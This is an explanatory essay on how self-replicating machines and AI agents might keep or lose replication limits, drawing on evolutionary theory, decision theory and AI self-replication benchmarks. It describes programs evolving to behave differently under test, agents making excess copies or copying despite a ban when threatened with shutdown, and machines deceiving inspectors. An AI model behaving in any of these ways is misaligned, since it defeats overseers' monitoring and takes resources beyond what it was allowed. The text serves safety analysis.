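Ellery and Eiben considered allowing some learning and evolution while steering their direction. They doubted that designers could do this safely, writing that "partial control is no control" and is more dangerous than none because it gives an illusion of control. That seems too strong for copying errors, since lowering p makes accidental escapes rarer even if p never reaches zero. The warning applies better to machines that can redesign themselves, because nobody can calculate p for a deliberate change from a copier's error rate.

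## What selection does to a limit over many generations

Accurate copying makes broken limiters rare, but it does nothing about one that has already broken. If the machine's offspring inherit the fault, it can spread through selection, the process by which inherited variants that leave more offspring become more common. Given enough generations, the descendants of one such machine among a million can become most of the population.

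### What selection needs

The evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin reduced natural selection to three conditions: individuals vary, later individuals resemble earlier ones, and some variants multiply faster than others (Hendrycks, 2023, *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*). None of these conditions requires genes, so they can apply to machines too.

A limiter is designed to reduce the number of copies, so a machine that loses it and otherwise works normally will leave more offspring than its neighbours. An engineer can predict this from the limiter's purpose, but would have to investigate whether a change to most other parts helps a machine multiply.

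The Price equation, which the population geneticist George Price published in 1970, measures the effect. In its simplest form it is

Δz = cov(w/w̄, z)

Here z is some inherited trait, Δz is the change in its average from one round to the next, and w is the number of machines that one machine leaves in the next round, including itself if it survives. w̄ is the average of w, and cov is the covariance, which measures how far two quantities rise and fall together. Let z be 1 for an escape and 0 for a machine with a working limiter, so that the average of z is the fraction of escapes, x. If limited machines have finished copying (w = 1) and each escape makes one copy per round (w = 2), the equation becomes

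Δx = x(1 − x)/(1 + x)

If half the machines are escapes, the fraction rises to two thirds in the next round. If only one in a million is an escape, the fraction almost doubles. If there are none, the fraction stays at zero until a copying error or a deliberate change produces the first one, because selection cannot create it.

Selection also continues under a limit enforced from outside. If a supplier provides chips for only 100 machines, the total stays at 100 whatever evolves. But a machine that takes chips faster than others, or needs fewer of them, will leave more offspring among the 100. The bacteria that evolved to grow on a tenth of their synthetic nutrient are an example of needing less. The population can therefore become harder to ration while its limiter still works.

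### How fast an escape takes over

Suppose Ellery's lunar factories have used up their tails and stopped replicating at about 1.6 million, except for one with a broken limiter, whose line doubles every year.

| Year | Escapes | Share of all machines |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.00006% |
| 10 | 1,024 | 0.06% |
| 14 | 16,384 | 1% |
| 18 | 262,144 | 14% |
| 21 | 2,097,152 | 57% |
| 25 | 33,554,432 | 95% |

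The escapes take 14 years to reach one per cent of the population and only seven more to become the majority. An inspector who checked 100 machines at random in the tenth year would have about a 6 per cent chance of finding an escape. A larger population would delay the takeover only slightly. The escapes would outnumber even Ellery's 282 billion interstellar probes after 39 doublings instead of 21.

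More generally, suppose that escapes grow at a rate a and limited machines at a rate b. Each population grows exponentially, so the ratio of escapes to limited machines after a time t is

E/L = (E₀/L₀) × e^(st), where s = a − b

E₀ and L₀ are the starting numbers of escaped and limited machines. Of their growth rates, only the difference, s, matters. Starting from one escape, the escaped machines catch up with the limited ones after ln(L₀)/s years. For 1.6 million limited machines, ln(L₀) is 14.3. If the escapes double every year while the number of limited machines stays constant, s is ln 2, or 0.69, and catching up takes 20.6 years. If the escapes grow only 3 per cent a year faster than the limited machines, it takes 476 years.

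The rule is awkward for designers because a stricter limiter gives a larger advantage to any machine that loses it. If a limiter only lengthens the doubling time from 12 months to 13, s is about 0.05, and an escaped machine's descendants need 268 years to catch up. A limiter that stops copying altogether gives an escaped machine the largest possible advantage.

Variants with a small advantage often disappear by accident before they can spread. In *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices* (2007), Yudkowsky gives the usual rule that a helpful mutation's chance of spreading is about twice its advantage, so a 3 per cent advantage gives a 6 per cent chance. These accidental losses protect a population in which machines wear out and need replacing, but they offer almost no protection against a factory that copies itself every year and lasts for decades, because it would probably have copied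 itself many times before an accident destroyed it.

Stopping the takeover requires removing escapes faster than they multiply, as police machines might. Another option is to replace machines regularly with fresh ones built from the original description. A reader replying to Yudkowsky's post notes that people constantly take in new gut microbes, which help to flush out old mutants. If the makers replace a random fraction f of the machines in each round, a line that would have doubled grows by a factor of 2(1 − f), so it shrinks only if they replace more than half. A line with a 3 per cent advantage shrinks if they replace just over 3 per cent. Regular replacement could therefore hold back slow drift without replacing many machines in each round, but it would be a poor defence against a full escape.

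### Slow replication only under test

Makers could also test machines and destroy the fast replicators. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), a collection of first-hand accounts from researchers who evolve programs, describes how a similar test failed for the computer scientist Charles Ofria. He wanted to study how programs cope with frequent mutations without letting their replication rate improve, so he measured mutants in a separate test and removed any that replicated faster than their parents. The rates held steady for a while and then began to rise again. The programs had evolved to detect the test and stop replicating during it, while replicating quickly everywhere else.

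Ofria made the test resemble normal conditions, which reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. He solved it by tracking replication rates in the main population and removing programs that replicated faster than their ancestors.

The programs had no model of themselves and no intention to deceive. Ofria's test removed programs that copied themselves quickly during the test, so selection favored those that were slow there and fast elsewhere. Factories that faced only occasional inspections would be under the same pressure, and a machine that can plan could evade inspection without evolving to do so. A limiter should therefore measure copying where it happens, for instance by counting finished machines.

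### Relatives and shared resources

Restraint does survive in nature under some conditions, and the biologist William Hamilton worked out one of them in 1964. Suppose a trait costs its bearer C offspring and gives others B extra offspring. Hamilton's rule states that selection favours the trait if

rB > C

The relatedness r measures how much more likely the recipients are than average to carry the same trait. Here the trait is the limiter, so even nearly identical machines can have a low r, because an escape can match its neighbours in every line of its description except the limiter. If all the machines draw on one store of ore, the ore that a limited machine leaves behind goes to limited machines and escapes in proportion to their numbers. r is then zero, and selection cannot favour restraint however large B is.

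Keeping offspring close to their parents raises r. Suppose 90 per cent of a limited machine's neighbours are also limited, compared with 30 per cent of an escape's neighbours. Then r is the difference, 0.6, and selection favours restraint if each copy a machine forgoes lets its neighbours build more than 1/0.6, or about 1.7, extra copies.

This condition is hard for a factory on the Moon to meet. If a factory leaves 100 tons of ore in the ground, its neighbours can use that ore to build one more 100-ton factory. B and C are both 1, so selection acts against restraint whenever r is below 1. Selection is more likely to favour restraint when overuse destroys something that would otherwise keep producing, as when a predator eats all its prey.

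### Groups that live or die together

Restraint can also spread when groups compete. In the invented example below, two colonies start with 100 machines each. The colony where more of the machines are limited builds nine times as many new machines as the other because it wastes less of its resources.

| Colony | Limited machines and escapes at the start | Limited machines and escapes in the next generation | Change in limited share |
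|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 and 10 | 765 and 135 | 90% to 85% |
| B | 10 and 90 | 6 and 94 | 10% to 6% |
| Both | 100 and 100 | 771 and 229 | 50% to 77% |

Escapes become more common within each colony, but limited machines become more common overall because colony A is so much more productive. If the colonies stay as they are, this gain is temporary, because escapes will keep increasing inside colony A until they dominate it. The limit lasts only if colonies die out and small groups of founders start new ones. A colony with a single founder starts out either entirely limited or entirely unlimited, so escapes have no limited neighbours to exploit. Animals also start from a single cell, which is one reason a cancer normally dies with its host.

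Star systems could serve as colonies for interstellar probes. If escapes used up a system's accessible material and wore out before sending probes elsewhere, their line would end there, and more restrained probes might later resettle the system. But escapes that launched their offspring early would leave the depleted system behind. Another reply under Yudkowsky's post makes this point about colonisers that use up common resources. They might be very rare at first but still come to dominate the frontier, where untouched stars are always available.

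### Viruses with limited movement

In 2006, the biologist Benjamin Kerr and colleagues tested the effect of movement with *E. coli* and T4, a virus that kills these bacteria. They divided the organisms among 192 small wells on two plates. Every 12 hours, a robot moved a sample from each well into fresh nutrient and carried some bacteria and viruses between wells. In one treatment they came only from neighbouring wells, while in the other they could come from any well.

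"Prudent" viruses, which used up the bacteria less aggressively, dominated when movement was local, but "rapacious" viruses evolved and took over when movement was unrestricted. These displaced prudent viruses that shared their bacteria, although the prudent ones were more productive when they had bacteria to themselves.

A virus that kills all the bacteria in its well has to reach living bacteria elsewhere before repeated dilution removes it. When movement is local, the descendants of a rapacious virus often arrive in wells that their relatives have already emptied. Prudent viruses also produce larger numbers, which helps them last until new bacteria arrive. When movement is unrestricted, rapacious viruses can find fresh wells more easily, so killing the bacteria nearby harms them less. *The evolution of imperfect prudence* uses the same reasoning to examine whether hosts might also evolve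 to restrain their own reproduction when they live close to their offspring.

A follow-up experiment, *Unrestricted migration favours virulent pathogens* (2010), traced rapacious behaviour in T4 to mutations in a single gene, rI. This gene normally helps T4 delay bursting an infected cell when other viruses attack the same cell. The mutations therefore disable a response to crowding, much as a fault might stop a probe from responding to its neighbours' beacons.

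These experiments are the best evidence here that selection can maintain restraint without an outside enforcer. But the prudent viruses only replicated more slowly, so the results do not show that selection would preserve a complete stop.

Limited movement would also be hard to guarantee among machines. A lunar factory might stay in one place, but if it can transmit its design by radio, the design can spread as freely as the rapacious viruses did. Ellery and Eiben proposed that replicators should be able to receive signals but not transmit them to one another, mainly to keep them from pooling their computing power. This would also mean that a machine that escaped its limit could pass its design only to the offspring it builds itself. However, machines that cannot transmit to one another could not use beacons to measure their population, so designers would have to choose between the two safeguards.

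### Would accurately copied machines evolve?

In his 2007 post, Yudkowsky replied to a claim that Darwinian evolution is as inescapable as gravity wherever competitors with limited resources can pass on their characteristics. He argued that the amount of selection matters. Stars that burn out early are less common in the sky, for example, but long-lived stars do not pass on their structure, so stars never build up adaptations for burning longer. Corporations compete too, but they resemble their parent companies too loosely for the effects of selection to accumulate over many generations.

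Machines that copy digital instructions, by contrast, would pass them on accurately, but with good encryption and error checking they would hardly vary. A physical fault might still pass from parent to offspring, but Yudkowsky expected the effect on replication to be tiny. In his example, a fault reduces a device's copying time from 1,000 seconds to 999.99999. By the rule for s, the descendants of one such device would need about 65,000 years to become as numerous as those of 1.6 million normal devices.

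He also pointed out that replicators would run out of material after relatively few generations. Lunar factories would outweigh the Moon after about sixty doublings. By his figures, a gene with a 3 per cent advantage takes 768 generations to spread, and a complex adaptation needs many such genes in succession. Evolution needs many deaths to make room for new variants, and durable machines might fill all the available space and stay there.

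This is a convincing argument against machines evolving elaborate new abilities by accident, but it gives little reassurance that a limiter will keep working. A reader replied under the post that a single mutation disabling one device's shutdown mechanism could start exponential growth. Sixty doublings are far too few to evolve a new organ, but an escaped machine needs only about 21 to outnumber 1.6 million factories. The variation in replication is also enormous here, because one machine copies itself indefinitely while the others have stopped. Ellery and Eiben likewise conclude that machines in a growing population will probably diverge eventually, and that error correction slows evolution but doesn't end it.

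Another reply is that designers might not keep the safeguards. Encrypted machines must work to decrypt their instructions and cannot adapt to new threats, so competitors might prefer machines that can evolve. Selection would then act on the safeguard through the choices of the machines' owners, even if the machines copied it perfectly.

Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, makes a similar argument about AI systems. He expects companies and armies to adopt and copy the systems that work best, and a system under weaker constraints has more options. For example, a system that only has to avoid getting caught breaking the law will sometimes outperform one that must never break it. He concludes that selection will tend to favour "selfish" systems, which increase their own propagation at the expense of others, whether or not they intend to. AI generations could also be very short, so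 this might happen much faster than biological evolution.

The philosophers Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, reply that evolution can be more or less Darwinian. When people choose which variants to copy, they can favour obedience and docility, as breeders did with dogs. According to an essay published by Human Progress, domestication is a better analogy for AI development than blind natural selection. Boudry and Friederich still accept that AI systems would be dangerous if they began to reproduce and compete without human supervision.

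Their concession covers most of the replicators proposed for space. A breeder controls which animals mate, but a factory that can make all its own parts can copy itself without anyone's approval. Domestication works better for machines that depend on a supplier, who can send chips only to lines that have stayed within their limits. Even then, the supplier can select only for what they can observe, as Ofria discovered.

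### Redesign as a source of variation

Yudkowsky's case for the stability of accurately copied devices assumes that variation comes from errors, but a machine that can redesign itself can also change its description on purpose. It can then build a successor from the new version, and the successor can copy that version faithfully. If different machines make different changes, and some of the resulting designs leave more offspring, all three of Lewontin's conditions hold even if every machine copies its description without error.

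Error correction then helps selection. Designers intend the code to protect the limiter, but it preserves whichever version the machine stores because it cannot distinguish a deliberate improvement from the original text. Once a redesign has removed the limiter, the code preserves that redesign.

Deliberate changes can also be far larger than accidental ones. Yudkowsky described a similar process in corporations, where people make complex, planned changes and bankruptcy removes some of the failures. A replicator that redesigns itself could combine planned changes with nearly perfect inheritance, which corporations lack.

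Hendrycks adds that inheritance does not require copying. An AI system could design a similar system, produce training data for it or imitate an older system's behaviour. The Price equation requires only some resemblance between generations, so a successor with entirely new hardware could still belong to a line that selection favours.

The complete Price equation has a second term for changes between parents and offspring:

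Δz = cov(w/w̄, z) + E[(w/w̄) × δ]

Here δ is the average difference between a machine's trait and the trait of the machines it leaves in the next round, and E is the average over the whole population. When copying is accurate, random errors contribute little to this term, but redesign can make it large in either direction. Machines could use redesign to repair limiters as well as to remove them. But if escaped machines double every round, repair alone would have to restore more than half of them each round to hold them back.

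A machine might also remove its limiter without wanting more offspring. A reserve limiter such as Ellery's virus does nothing in a healthy machine, so a machine trying to make its successors lighter or cheaper could discard it as unnecessary. Freitas and Merkle argue that replicators which cannot evolve should have a simpler and less capable architecture than those that can. Such a replicator would have to give up the ability to redesign itself.

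## Restraint as the machine's own goal

Whether a self-aware machine maintains its limiter or removes it depends on its goals. For example, if the mechanism that shortens Ellery's tail of memory cells jams, a factory can detect the fault by comparing the tail's length with the number of copies it has built. But detecting the fault does not determine whether the factory repairs the mechanism or keeps copying.

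### Understanding without a motive

One suggestion is to program interstellar probes to understand the dangers of uncontrolled replication, including that unlimited copying could use up the material of whole planetary systems. This understanding would give a probe a reason to hold back only if it cared about something that the outcome would harm. A probe that cared only about surveying stars might instead use the same understanding to work out who would try to stop it.

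The philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, set out in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent has for its own sake. Some philosophers disagree because they think a fully rational agent would recognise moral reasons and act on them. Bostrom replies that by intelligence he means skill at prediction and planning, which a machine could have without being rational in that fuller sense. A replicator needs only that skill to get around a limiter.

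Understanding still helps when the machine already values something that runaway copying would damage. For example, a probe that wants to send reports home for a million years has reason to avoid making descendants that would compete with it for fuel, but it can act on that reason only if it can foresee the competition.

Hintze (2026) similarly tries to reason with present AI systems, ending *Self-Replicating Language Models* with a note asking any model that reads it not to make itself evolve. Hintze argues that evolving replicators compete for resources, perhaps with humans, and that a model's distant descendants would no longer be that model. These reasons apply only to a model that cares about people or about staying as it is.

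### Why copies help with almost any goal

According to two well-known arguments, a machine will often try to copy itself even if nobody gave it that goal. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that systems which pursue goals will tend to protect themselves and gather resources unless their designers counteract this. He expected that a chess-playing robot built without special precautions would resist being switched off, break into other machines and copy itself. Bostrom calls such aims instrumental, because they are useful for reaching many different final goals.

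Copying serves several of these aims. A copy can finish the work if an accident destroys the original, gather material somewhere else, or work at the same time as the original. It also has the same goals, at least at first, so the original does not have to persuade or pay it.

The argument describes a tendency, and the drawbacks of copying can outweigh it. Each copy uses metal and energy that the machine might need for its main task, and the copy might malfunction or provoke the machine's owners. Copies also do little to advance some goals. A machine whose goal is to finish one weld and switch itself off has no use for copies, unless it doubts it can finish alone.

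### When another copy is worth building

Suppose a machine wants to get at least one beacon to a distant asteroid. Each copy that it sends succeeds with probability 0.9, independently of the others, and one success is enough. The machine values success at 1 and failure at 0. With n copies, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.1^n, so the n-th copy adds

0.9 × 0.1^(n−1)

If each copy costs the machine 0.001 on the same scale, it should build copies as long as this gain is larger than 0.001.

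| Copies | Chance of success | Gain from the last copy | Gain after cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.899 |
| 2 | 0.99 | 0.09 | 0.089 |
| 3 | 0.999 | 0.009 | 0.008 |
| 4 | 0.9999 | 0.0009 | −0.0001 |

The machine stops at three copies. With no penalty per copy, every further copy would be worth building, because each slightly reduces the remaining risk. Even a penalty of a billionth per copy would make the machine stop at nine.

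This looks reassuring, but it depends on the machine being sure of the 0.9. Suppose the cost is 0.00001, at which a machine that is sure of the figure builds five copies. Now let it give a 1 per cent chance to the possibility that the asteroid is much harder to reach, so that each copy succeeds only one time in a hundred. In that case extra copies remain useful for a long time, and the n-th copy adds about

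0.01 × 0.01 × 0.99^(n−1)

This stays above 0.00001 until the 230th copy, so a slight doubt has multiplied the number of copies by 46. Bostrom describes a related problem with a machine whose goal is to make exactly a million paperclips. It can never be certain that it has counted them correctly, so it may keep using resources to check.

Designers could tell the machine to accept a 99 per cent chance of success, which two copies provide. But a thousand copies would also meet that standard, so the machine needs some penalty or rule that makes it prefer two.

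A goal without an upper limit is harder to restrain. If the machine wants as many working beacons as possible and values each at 1, every copy adds 0.9, however many there are already. A fixed penalty of 0.001 per copy would never stop it, because the penalty would have to exceed 0.9 or rise with the number of copies. If the penalty for the n-th copy were 0.001 × n, for example, the machine would gain nothing by building more than 900.

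### A cost, a rule or a final goal

A machine that assigns a penalty to each copy will weigh restraint against its other goals. In the beacon example, if success became a thousand times more valuable, the machine would build six copies instead of three. That may be sensible in an emergency, but it means the designer has to predict how much the machine will value everything else. The designer must also decide whose copies count toward the penalty. Counting only the copies a machine builds itself limits its offspring but does not stop the population from growing, so the penalty should cover all its descendants.

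A fixed rule, such as "build at most three copies", applies however valuable the machine's goal is. But the machine still wants whatever a fourth copy would achieve, so it will look for the closest plan that the rule permits. Yudkowsky has called this the problem of the nearest unblocked strategy. The machine might build a factory identical to itself except for one bolt, or pay someone else to build the copy. The rule also covers only the machine's own conduct, so it gives the machine no reason to interfere if another machine escapes.

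A machine with a final goal of keeping the population small would interfere with other replicators and look after its own limiter. This is the only arrangement in which the machine uses its intelligence to uphold the limit. But copies help with almost any goal, including keeping the number of replicators small. A machine whose goal is that no more than 100 replicators exist anywhere might build an army of copies to destroy everyone else's replicators, then dismantle the army. It might also take control of human factories that could make new replicators.

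The machine could avoid much of this by having a narrower goal, such as wanting no more than 100 descendants of its own at any time. It would then have a reason to police its descendants and leave other people's machines alone. The army would break this limit for as long as it existed. This seems the most promising version, especially when combined with a disincentive to filling the whole quota. Whether the machine's successors would keep the goal when they redesign themselves is a separate problem.

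### One more copy for each

Replicators that each prefer a small population may still produce a large one. Suppose two factories share an ore field. Each extra copy gives the factory that builds it 3 units of benefit, but it also uses up ore, which does 4 units of harm split equally between the two factories. If only one factory copies itself, it gets 3 − 2 = 1 and the other gets −2. If both do, each gets 3 − 4 = −1.

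| First factory's choice | Its payoff if the other holds back | Its payoff if the other copies |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 0 | −2 |
| Copy | 1 | −1 |

Each factory does better by copying itself, whatever the other does, so both copy and end up worse off than if both had held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. In 1968 the ecologist Garrett Hardin described the version with many players as the tragedy of the commons, in which herders each add cattle to a shared pasture.

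Suppose each copy gives its builder a benefit b and does total harm h, shared equally among n machines. A machine gains by copying itself if b is greater than h/n, but the group loses if b is less than h. With 100 machines, a benefit of 1 and a harm of 5, a machine that copies itself gains 0.95 and harms each of the others by 0.05. If all 100 copy themselves, each loses 4. The incentive to copy grows with the population, because each machine bears a smaller share of the harm it does.

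The dilemma arises only if each machine's goal is to maximise its own output. Two factories with identical programs can still have different goals if the program instructs each to maximise "my production". If both instead aim to produce the most solar cells for Earth, whichever makes them, each counts the whole harm of 4 against the benefit of 3 and holds back. Designers can remove this conflict by writing the goal so that it does not refer to the machine itself. The machines would still have to agree on the facts, such as how much ore is left.

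### Copies that reason alike

Exact copies may be able to hold back even when their goals conflict. Suppose both factories run the same program on the same information, and both know it. They will then make the same decision, so holding back is better, because each gets 0 if both hold back and −1 if both copy.

Philosophers disagree about this argument. Under causal decision theory, an agent chooses the act that would cause the best result. One factory's choice does not cause the other's, so a factory following this theory still copies itself. Under evidential decision theory, an agent chooses the act that is the best evidence of a good result. One factory's restraint is evidence that its twin is holding back too, so a factory following this theory holds back. Functional decision theory leads to the same choice by treating the two decisions as one calculation that runs in two places. For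 the argument to work, identical, self-aware machines therefore also need a decision theory that takes their similarity into account.

The similarity doesn't have to be perfect. Suppose the other factory makes the same choice with probability q. Holding back then has an expected payoff of −2(1 − q), while copying has one of 1 − 2q. Holding back is better if

−2(1 − q) > 1 − 2q, or q > 0.75

So these two factories could tolerate some differences. But machines that start out identical will soon have different surroundings, wear and memories, and an escape does not share the reasoning at all. Still, one escape need not end the restraint of the rest, even in a crowd. In the example with 100 machines, if m of them reason alike, either all m copy or none do. If they copy, each gains 1 and loses 0.05 × m, so they are better off with restraint when m is more than 20. Their restraint does not stop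 the other machines from multiplying, though, and selection favours those that do.

In 1983, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter tried the argument on people by giving a 20-player dilemma to friends he thought likely to see that they would all reason the same way. Fourteen of them chose the selfish option, though people are a poor guide to how exact copies would behave.

Identical reasoning can also cause problems. If 100 identical machines see that the population needs exactly one more member, either all of them will build one or none will. Each could build with a probability of 1 in 100, but then there is a 37 per cent chance that none do and a 26 per cent chance that two or more do. Serial numbers solve this, because the machines can all reason that the one with the lowest number should build, and only that machine will.

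Machines could also inspect one another's programs. The game theorist Moshe Tennenholtz showed in 2004 that a program can safely cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma by cooperating only with exact copies of itself. Even a harmless edit to one copy would end the cooperation. A machine could also show its neighbour the original program while running a different one, and could deceive a supplier that demands a signed description in the same way.

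### Self-binding

A machine that wants restraint now may expect its goals to change later, for instance through damage or new experience. It can guard against this by installing a limiter that it cannot later undo, just as Ulysses had his crew tie him to the mast because he knew that the Sirens' song would change his mind.

A machine may also limit its own replication so that others will trust it. Suppose a supplier will send chips worth 5 to a factory that gives up the ability to make extra copies, and those copies are worth 2 to the factory. The factory gains 3 by accepting. Once the chips arrive, it would gain another 2 by breaking the deal. A supplier who foresees this won't send chips in return for a promise, so the factory benefits from making the limit irreversible. In the commons, a machine that limits only itself gives up its own gain without stopping its neighbours from taking theirs,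 so it needs a limit that takes effect only if theirs do too.

A machine that can build its own parts can't easily make a limit on itself irreversible, because it can cut through a lock or replace a burnt fuse. Destroying a capacity that took a whole industry to create would work better. For example, a factory with its own chip plant could melt the plant down and depend on imported chips from then on. The chip supplier could confirm this by inspecting the wreckage, which is easier than proving that every copy of a file has been deleted.

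The machine could instead encrypt the program that runs its builder and split the key among five holders. With a method that the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979, any three holders can restore the key, but two learn nothing about it. If each holder has a 10 per cent chance of being lost, fewer than three survive in about 0.9 per cent of cases. If each has a 1 per cent chance of turning malicious, three or more do so in about one in 100,000 cases. These figures assume that holders fail independently, so they should not all be copies of the machine they restrain. The machine must also honestly erase its own copy of the key and the unencrypted program.

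Self-binding reduces a machine's flexibility. A machine that has melted its chip plant cannot rebuild the population if a disaster destroys every other machine. Divided keys allow exceptions, but a future version of the machine could try to persuade three of the holders that there is an emergency.

### Whether AI agents can copy themselves

Current AI agents offer a little evidence about how machines that plan treat replication. An agent here is a language model (a neural network that produces text) connected to software that lets it run commands. Copying an agent usually means copying the file that holds the model's weights and starting a second program from it.

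Most experiments have measured capability. According to *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025), Xudong Pan and colleagues instructed agents to copy themselves in studies from 2024 and 2025, and 11 of the 32 systems tested did so from start to finish. The *SOCK* benchmark (2025) scores models on five tasks with ordinary command-line tools.

*RepliBench*, a 2025 benchmark from the UK AI Security Institute, divides self-replication into 86 tasks in 20 families, which cover obtaining resources and model weights, installing the weights on other computers and staying there. The first five models tested could rent cloud computers and write self-propagating programs, but they struggled with identity checks and with setting up copies that would last. The institute reasons that a model that cannot do these tasks probably cannot replicate on its own, though passing them all would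 not prove that it could.

Scores have risen quickly. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time on 11 of the evaluations, while two models exceeded 60 per cent by the summer of 2025. The top score was 84 per cent for obtaining computing power but only 46 per cent for installing a copy on another computer. The institute thought models were unlikely to succeed outside simplified tests. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, May 2026) reported agents that carried out the whole sequence on deliberately vulnerable test machines, but the researchers had told the agents to do so and were explicitly measuring capability, not propensity.

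Hintze tested replication closer to von Neumann's scheme. A small model produces a text that serves as its genome. When run as a program, this text builds a new model and trains it to produce the same text. Hintze asked nine leading models to write such a genome, and five could write one whose offspring also replicated. One request failed because the provider's filter, a limiter outside the machine, blocked it.

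These small replicators contain little information beyond their own genome, so they cannot consider whether to stop. The expense of replicating limits larger ones. Hintze had a model with 0.6 billion parameters (adjustable weights) train an offspring on the parent's output. This took two days on a rented processor, and the offspring beat chance on standard tests by only about a third as much as its parent did. Copying the weights file is cheap and exact, so expense limits that kind of replication much less.

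### Whether they make more copies than they need

Zhang and colleagues at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory came closer to measuring restraint. They put agents in charge of a service on a Kubernetes cluster, a group of computers whose software can start and stop copies of a program on request. They gave the agents tasks in which copying would help, but did not tell them to replicate. They tested 21 systems ten times on each of two tasks. The systems comprised 18 different models, three of which were tested both with and without a step-by-step reasoning mode.

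In the first task, requests arrived faster than the service could handle, and the agent had to bring the load back to a healthy level. Three running copies were enough. In the second, an automatic process kept shutting down copies of the service, and the agent had to keep it available. Adding copies to the existing group didn't help because the process removed those too, so the agent had to start a separate group. Zhang and colleagues recorded each agent's success rate and its overuse rate, the share of runs in which it made more copies than the task required.

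| System | Overload: too many copies | Overload: task completed | Shutdowns: too many copies | Shutdowns: task completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 100% | 90% | 40% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0% | 100% | 70% | 70% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30% | 100% | 80% | 20% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 10% | 90% | 80% | 50% |
| GPT-4o | 10% | 90% | 60% | 20% |
| o4-mini | 60% | 90% | 30% | 0% |
| Qwen-2.5-72b | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
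| Llama-3.1-70b | 0% | 40% | 0% | 0% |

The two Claude models in the table made exactly as many copies as they needed in the first task and far too many in the second, so their restraint in one did not predict restraint in the other. In at least one of the tasks, 14 of the 21 systems made too many copies in half or more of their runs. Zhang and colleagues conclude that more than half of the agents have a pronounced tendency towards uncontrolled replication.

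A low overuse rate does not always show restraint. Llama-3.1-70b never overshot, but it rarely completed anything. Qwen-2.5-72b has a rate of zero in the second task, although in one recorded run it repeatedly ordered nine copies within the group that the process was shutting down. The rate also doesn't measure how far a model overshot. GPT-4o made 38 copies over ten runs of the first task and overshot in only one, so that run must account for at least 11 of them.

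Zhang and colleagues then repeated the first task but imposed restraint as a fixed rule that conflicted with it, telling four of the systems that they were not permitted to use any of the cluster's resources. Claude 3.7 Sonnet stopped copying itself completely and left the task undone. o4-mini copied itself in two runs, down from nine. Qwen3-32b, without its reasoning mode, still copied itself in nine of ten runs. Zhang and colleagues write that the Claude models all complied, but their table shows that Claude Sonnet 4 made copies in every run, though never too many.

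When the instructions added that failure would lead to the agent's shutdown, o4-mini copied itself in three runs, up from two, and overshot in two, up from none. The paper treats this as a worrying sign that self-preservation can override a rule. With ten runs per condition, differences this small could easily be chance. Even a system that never overshoots in ten runs could have a true overshoot rate of up to 26 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.

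Follow-up work has added little on this question so far. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of newer models for other risks, but its replication results are for the same 21 systems. Those systems are now well behind the best available, so the results are weak evidence of how current models would behave.

### What the tests leave open about motives

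An agent in these experiments may make copies to complete its task. It had good reason to, because its instructions were to keep a service available, with no maximum number of copies and no penalty for extra ones. By the calculation in the beacon example, an agent that was slightly unsure of success had no reason to stop.

This explanation, which doesn't require a desire for copies, fits some of the recorded runs well. Claude 3.7 Sonnet started a separate group of three copies, which was the right solution. It then checked the old group, found that it was still shrinking and started three more copies elsewhere. Qwen3-8b made fewer excess copies in the first task with its reasoning mode on, and in one run its reasoning raised the possibility that its readings were out of date before it added more. Zhang and colleagues think that reasoning helps because the agent checks its work.

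The agents were also poor at identifying which program was their own. In another run, Qwen3-8b picked the first service in an alphabetical list, which was a decoy, and ordered first five copies of it and then ten. The overuse rate can therefore include copies of something other than the agent. For models that run only on their developers' computers, the experiment copied the surrounding software and its settings but not the model itself. It is unclear whether such an agent would regard the result as another of itself.

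Researchers could test between these explanations by stating a penalty for each copy, giving the agent reliable confirmation that the task is finished, or setting a task in which copying does not help. An agent that makes extra copies only because it is unsure the task is done should then stop early, while one that has copying as a goal in itself should continue. A planning agent that recognised the test could still hold back until it was over. Ofria's programs held back in this way without planning.

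## Passing the limit on to successors

A machine that copies itself without changing its design passes on its limiter unless it makes a copying error, which an error-correcting code can help correct. If it builds something different, it has to judge whether the new design will keep the limit, and the code can't help with that.

*Artificial Intelligence for Interstellar Travel* (Hein and Baxter, 2018) describes probes of both kinds. The "Explorer" makes parts from instructions that engineers loaded before launch. The "Philosopher" writes new instructions. It decides what to study after it arrives, designs its own equipment and may build replicas for other stars. A replicating probe would probably need to write new instructions, because asteroids, comets and planets differ in composition and a mining process that works on one may fail on another.

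Hein and Baxter suggest running the Philosopher on a Gödel machine, a theoretical design by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber. One part of the program acts in the world, while another searches for a proof that some change to the program would earn more reward over the machine's lifetime. When it finds a proof, the machine makes the change. The machine can rewrite any part of its program, including the proof searcher and the utility function, the formula that scores outcomes. Hein and Baxter leave open how anyone could be sure that such a machine would not take harmful actions.

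Suppose a Philosopher probe has Ellery's tail of magnetic memory cells and reaches a planetary system with too little accessible iron to make more. It designs a successor that stores its description in another medium, but copies word for word the instruction to remove one magnetic ring before each round. The successor has no rings, so it either never copies itself or never stops, depending on how its software handles a missing part. A checksum would show only that the instruction is intact. To keep the limit, the probe has to know what the instruction was for and write a new one that suits the new body.

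### What a builder preserves

A planning machine has a reason to build successors that share its goals, because it will usually achieve more of them if its successors pursue them too. Bostrom called this tendency goal-content integrity.

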